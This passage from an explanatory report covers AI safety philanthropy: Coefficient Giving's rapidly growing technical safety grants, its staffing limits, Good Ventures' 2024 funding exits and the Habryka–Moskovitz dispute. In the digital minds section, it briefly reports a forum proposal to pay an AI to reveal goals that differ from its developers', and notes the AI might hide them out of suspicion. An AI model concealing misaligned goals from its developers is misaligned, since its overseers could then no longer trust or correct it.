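MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, a figure Berger quotes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He also disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. That share is high, but MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, and people that capable and motivated might well have entered the field anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed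 a place would better show how much the programme adds.

### Too slow, then much faster

For several years, Open Philanthropy spent less on technical safety than it later wished it had. In 2024, it committed less to technical research than the $59 million it had committed to just two groups, CHAI and CSET, in 2021. The table shows what happened next, using figures from the CEO's letter and from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

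| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical safety research |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical safety research |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion, expected | Technical safety, security and field-building |

The broader figures are commitments, some of which grantees will receive over several years. They are hard to reconcile with the Chronicle of Philanthropy's 2025 estimate that the couple had given more than $580 million to AI safety in total. The broader figures for 2024 and 2025 alone add up to $519 million, and including CSET's grants brings the total above $600 million. The Chronicle probably used a narrower definition or an earlier cut-off.

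Berger admitted in Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 that the rate of spending on technical safety had been "too slow" and that the organisation was now trying to catch up. One reason was a failed search for a senior outside expert to run the programme, which Peter Favaloro took over in late 2024. The other was disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Berger thought he and his colleagues had been too slow to notice that progress in AI was making such work more useful. Researchers had once had to argue about how a very capable system might behave, but they could now test some of those predictions on real models and try out countermeasures.

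He also thought the organisation had been slow to hire for information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models. It had recognised the problem early, but for several years no one on staff was clearly responsible for it.

The organisation had said it would accept a 90% chance of failure, so its disappointment is a little surprising, and a few weak results should not have deterred it much. Its more serious mistake was relying on evidence from older AI systems after the systems had changed.

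In early 2025, Favaloro's team published a call for proposals that listed the research it most wanted and offered at least $40 million. It changed its usual approval process to move faster on this call. Technical safety giving more than tripled that year, to $157 million across more than 200 grants.

By March 2026, other teams were considering similar changes. Six months later, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and cut several steps. It approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation, whereas an investigation alone would normally have taken one to three months. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

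### The billion-dollar year

Berger was still cautious in March 2026, writing that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. His staff could expand existing grantees or spend far more time per dollar helping to start new organisations that might use much more money in 2027 and 2028. If he had to choose, he preferred the longer-term growth.

By May, Coefficient Giving expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, with additional grants from other donors it advised. In September it said it was on course to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. The May and September totals are not directly comparable, because the first covers one donor and the second covers particular kinds of work, but both are far above what Berger's letter suggested.

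He was cautious because he assumed that new organisations would need a great deal of work before they could take large sums, and this assumption mostly turned out to be wrong. In July, a nonprofit founded the month before announced a grant of up to $160 million. Coefficient Giving had also sped up its approvals in the spring and was making bigger grants. Most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, date from 2026.

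Staff at Coefficient Giving had also come to expect transformative AI sooner. They thought many new donors might arrive, and wanted organisations to be ready to use the money. Good Ventures was speeding up its giving everywhere, not only in AI. According to Reid, it had long wanted to spend faster. The 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations was also $1 billion, compared with the $87 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to GiveWell-recommended charities in 2024. Even so, Good Ventures had stopped funding some smaller areas, including some within AI.

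The $160 million grant went to Resolution, a group led by Geoffrey Irving that does theoretical and experimental alignment research. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The full sum is slightly more than all the technical safety grants of 2025 combined. Only $108 million is certain, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, and the other $52 million depends on how well the group hires and how much computing power it needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

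Ten years earlier, Open Philanthropy had refused to give MIRI $3 million for theoretical research on AI safety. AI systems can now help with the theory, and Resolution plans to use them to speed up research that might give much greater confidence that an AI will behave as intended, or show why this is so hard to achieve. The argument for funding such work is stronger than it was in 2016 because AI systems have since proved important mathematical results. However, a proof is only useful for safety if its assumptions hold for the systems companies build, and faster mathematics does not guarantee that.

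### Is the shortage one of staff or of money?

Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is now staff time. In its May recruitment post, it estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It said that if it hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It had extended the application deadline because of too few applicants, and it often hired fewer people than planned. Some of the people it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies.

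The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced, and named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Alexander has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn. The fund hires people with experience of the community for a month or two to allocate millions of dollars, based on fairly simple judgements about which groups seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop if it does more harm than good.

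The author of the post, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's teams, gave four reasons why a good group might still lack money:

- It may want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff cannot investigate every grantee again every few months.
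- It may be waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

More grantmakers would solve only the last two problems. The first requires more donors. The second is a decision about standards, and it answers Alexander's dilemma, because a grant can be worth making for one fund and still fall below another's standard. But that answer is awkward if the money would otherwise sit idle. In September, Coefficient Giving itself argued that an organisation benefits more from money today than from money in two years, since hiring and planning take time.

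The author replied more convincingly that the new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps, designing projects to fill them and recruiting founders, whereas Tallinn's fund mainly responds to applications. Coefficient Giving had closed one call for proposals to make time for this work. It wanted, for example, a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialist outside auditors.

Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, is the largest public version of this effort. It invites people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares the institutions AI needs with aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Coefficient Giving thinks many suitable founders now work at AI companies. The project uses talent scouts, workshops and pitch days, and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

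Recent grants suggest that the staffing problem limits the number of new projects more than it limits total spending. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Both were existing grantees, so funding them was much closer to what Alexander had asked for than to the slow work of creating an organisation. A few grants of this size can add up to hundreds of millions of dollars without requiring many more staff.

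They also make the field more dependent on one funder. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises other wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety, and Tallinn's fund gave about $35 million. Both amounts are much smaller than Coefficient Giving's $351 million, and Resolution has no other funder so far. A group that finds a second donor may not be much safer, because both donors could lose money at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz, Tallinn and the AI company employees who may become the next large donors are all heavily exposed to AI.

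## Good Ventures' 2024 decision to stop funding some areas

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", or lines of work within a larger focus area. By default, it would also not take on new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it dropped made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation was not closing any whole programme, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in the areas it still funded.

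Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. The foundation had expanded quickly for a couple of years, and each new line of work took time and energy from its leaders. They now wanted to support fewer strategies, ones they believed in more. Good Ventures told the affected grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

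The announcement gave no dollar figure, but a rough ceiling can be estimated from later accounts. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, so the 2024 total was very roughly $670 million. Other donors supplied about $100 million of that, which leaves about $570 million from Good Ventures. Five percent of that gives a ceiling of a little under $30 million a year.

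### Which areas lost funding

Good Ventures did not publish a full list of the areas it stopped funding. The best evidence about which AI work was affected comes from Berger, who told effective altruists about the decision in an online forum and announced a partial reversal there sixteen months later.

Berger's one example in 2024 was digital minds research, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. The foundation was mainly refusing to enter a new area. In a later announcement, Berger pointed to two other restrictions, on right-of-centre AI policy groups and on some research into humanity's long-run future. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, also wrote about Good Ventures not funding right-of-centre work.

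The decision also affected groups tied to the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom worried about AI long before most researchers did. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the community's main online forum, LessWrong, and a conference campus called Lighthaven. He said Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone, even though the nonprofit worked on AI safety. Moskovitz effectively confirmed this when he told Habryka that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community.

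Outside AI, participants in the forum discussion named wild animal welfare and all work on invertebrates, including farmed shrimp.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions in the discussion at length. He has since deleted his account, so the forum now shows his comments as anonymous, as it does some comments by other people. A surviving record shows many of his comments under his name, and the rest can be identified from replies that address or quote him.

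Moskovitz began by writing that he spent energy on nearly every area the couple funded, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. For example, he was anxious about retribution for their national political work, but he believed in that work. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being persuaded that insects deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing, and he had deferred to others "until it became too much".

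This helps explain why the couple made a cut that saved so little money, since a small grant can cause as much worry as a large one. But it doesn't explain why digital minds research would take up more of his attention than technical AI safety, which had far more grantees. One participant asked about this, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying the couple were not convinced. Moskovitz said he generally thought the dropped areas were valuable in expectation, but the rest of his explanation had little to do with time.

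Moskovitz felt responsible for what grantees did, and he did not want to keep discovering that he had funded a platform for "somebody I personally loathe". He also described what followed a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed the couple for backing Boudin, although the grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for him. A public clarification helped only a little. Moskovitz had once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose its own grants, so that the couple could say they did not control the choices. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept this.

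The role of reputation caused the most confusion. Habryka guessed that the couple wanted to avoid work that could damage their public image or was "weird" in some other way that could harm them. Moskovitz at first called this basically right. He added that such work also harmed effective altruism as a whole, since research on digital minds could lead people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the Terminator films. When readers took him to mean that he cared only about public relations, he withdrew his agreement. He wrote that the work also caused stress and used up attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. He considered digital minds worthy of moral concern and hoped that another donor would fund the research.

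The cuts were a poor way to avoid bad press, if that was the aim. One participant pointed out that most of the hostile coverage of effective altruism in the previous year was about areas that Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz agreed that the attacks would continue and said he would settle for fewer of them.

Moskovitz had also lost some trust in his advisers. He and his colleagues had first tried to deal with problem grants individually, but he found that he couldn't predict from his initial impression of a grant whether he would later regret it. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust the community by default, and added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." The 50/40/10 rule of 2017 had left room for some grants on trust, but by 2024 he was unwilling to fund whole areas on that basis. Berger had already written that the couple, especially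 Tuna, were becoming more involved, and that some decisions his staff had recently been making alone would now reflect the couple's views.

Moskovitz told Habryka that he would rather stop funding the rationalist community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if the funding did more good than harm on average. This departs sharply from the expected-value reasoning behind hits-based giving. A donor may reasonably weigh his own stress against a grant's benefits, but a grantee cannot do much about that stress, because better results would not necessarily reduce it.

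### Habryka's objection

Habryka thought "fewer priorities" was the wrong description. He concluded from an email and what he had heard privately that Good Ventures had blacklisted particular methods, associations and conclusions, including some in causes it still supported. For example, it excluded Lightcone although AI safety was one of its top priorities. He wanted Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk.

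He also argued that digital minds research was part of AI safety, since its researchers were trying to work out how to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. As an example, another participant suggested that developers might offer an AI system something it wants in return for revealing that its goals differ from theirs. To do this, they would need some idea of what it wants. A third person doubted that this would work, because the AI would have good reason to suspect a trick. Either way, the proposal is about preventing an AI takeover, and a funder that avoids the subject of AI interests would find the proposal hard to investigate.

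Habryka made his most serious charge, about the effect on staff, in a 2025 podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. From then on, he said, a good project had to pose obviously little risk to the couple's reputation. If he is right, staff turned away some projects that the couple would have accepted, and the real list of exclusions was longer than the official one.

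The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response. Habryka had lost funding because of the decision and had told Moskovitz in 2024 that he thought the couple's giving as a whole was quite bad for the world. A commenter on the episode objected that reducing Moskovitz's reasons to reputation left out his sense of responsibility and the other downsides he had described. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings but had confirmed the broad picture.

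Moskovitz conceded to Habryka that he had needed to cut in "broad strokes" because he could not know every grantee, and Habryka accepted this as a reasonable summary. When Habryka said that staff were afraid to pursue certain ideas, Moskovitz answered that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", that he had not intended this and that he would try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's reading of how the staff felt, so his answer does not independently confirm it. Berger's announcement is better evidence. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention, which gives staff a reason to avoid controversial work whether or not it is on a list.

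Habryka's description, "blacklist", is more accurate for Lightcone, which worked on a priority cause and lost its funding because of its community, not because Good Ventures was funding fewer causes. The word is less fair to the rest of the decision, since Moskovitz and Tuna publicly hoped that others would fund the areas they were leaving, and Berger invited donors interested in digital minds to contact him.

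### The partial reversal and Lightcone Commons

On 1 October 2025, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was again open to funding digital minds research on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future, but only case by case. He did not mention the rationalist community.

He did not think the change mattered much in practice, because Open Philanthropy could by then take such proposals to other donors. It probably mattered more for policy than he suggested. Republicans had controlled the White House and Congress since January, and a funder that could support few groups on the right would have had trouble reaching the people writing federal AI policy.

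In July 2026, Moskovitz appeared as a prospective backer of a platform run by Habryka. Habryka launched the platform, which lets donors fund projects together, in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Evaluators, including Habryka and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, rank the projects they would support. Donors can follow the evaluators they trust or choose projects themselves.

Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose Tallinn brings $10 million and Moskovitz brings $5 million, and both want a group to receive $300,000. Tallinn pays $200,000 and Moskovitz pays $100,000. If Tallinn thinks the group should get $400,000, he pays the last $100,000 alone.

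Habryka's tentative list of funders had about $5 million from Moskovitz in the first round, rising to $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. Donors could still change their minds at that stage, and the figure for Moskovitz comes from Habryka, so it is evidence only of a planned gift. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says the first round's grants have since been decided.

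The platform leaves Moskovitz in full control of his own money, as he had asked in 2024, so the plan does not mean that he trusts the community's judgement again. But he cannot block anyone else's grants. At the standard 3% fee, a $5 million contribution would also bring Lightcone $150,000, some of which would help run a platform that might fund people he dislikes. He seems willing to accept this when other donors are visibly making their own choices.

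### Dependence on one donor

Berger called the reliance on Good Ventures a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes. When one foundation supplies most of a field's money, a line of research can end because two people lose interest, regardless of its merits. Everyone working on it then has to look for new funding at once, with few other donors to apply to. The 2024 exits were small, but they surprised the affected grantees, and Berger apologised for not anticipating the problem better.

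Moskovitz also wanted more donors. He argued that he seemed powerful only because Open Philanthropy had no other donor to fund the grants he refused, and he said he would be happy to leave its board. Leaving would not have changed much, because Good Ventures would still have decided how to spend its money.

Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for part of the problem. He had worked on the software behind Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help additional donors give money away. Open Philanthropy had declined to support this work and, by his account, repeatedly discouraged it. Another participant thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for tools that helped him give. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it. He had thought more donors were coming when FTX's founder began giving on a large scale, but lost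 that hope when the exchange collapsed in 2022.

The two men also disagreed about what would attract new donors. Habryka believed unusual research had helped bring in people such as Tallinn and Buterin, and cutting it would drive talent and money away. Moskovitz thought the movement's tolerance of fringe views was putting off other funders.

Outside money has grown since then, which is some evidence against the more pessimistic prediction. Coefficient Giving expanded its partnerships team from 2 people to 10 by early 2026, and donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled their contribution in 2025, to over $200 million. Their share of the total rose only from about 15% to about 20%, however, because Good Ventures also increased its contribution, from roughly $570 million to roughly $800 million.

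Those figures cover every cause, so they don't show how far the dependence has eased in AI. Open Philanthropy's first major partnership with outside funders, according to its newsletter, was a fund of more than $100 million to reduce lead poisoning. Other donors would have to give $250 million in 2026, on top of Good Ventures' expected $1 billion, to supply even a fifth of the AI money. Lightcone Commons hoped to distribute $15 million to $25 million every three months, or at most about $100 million a year, and some of that would be Moskovitz's money.
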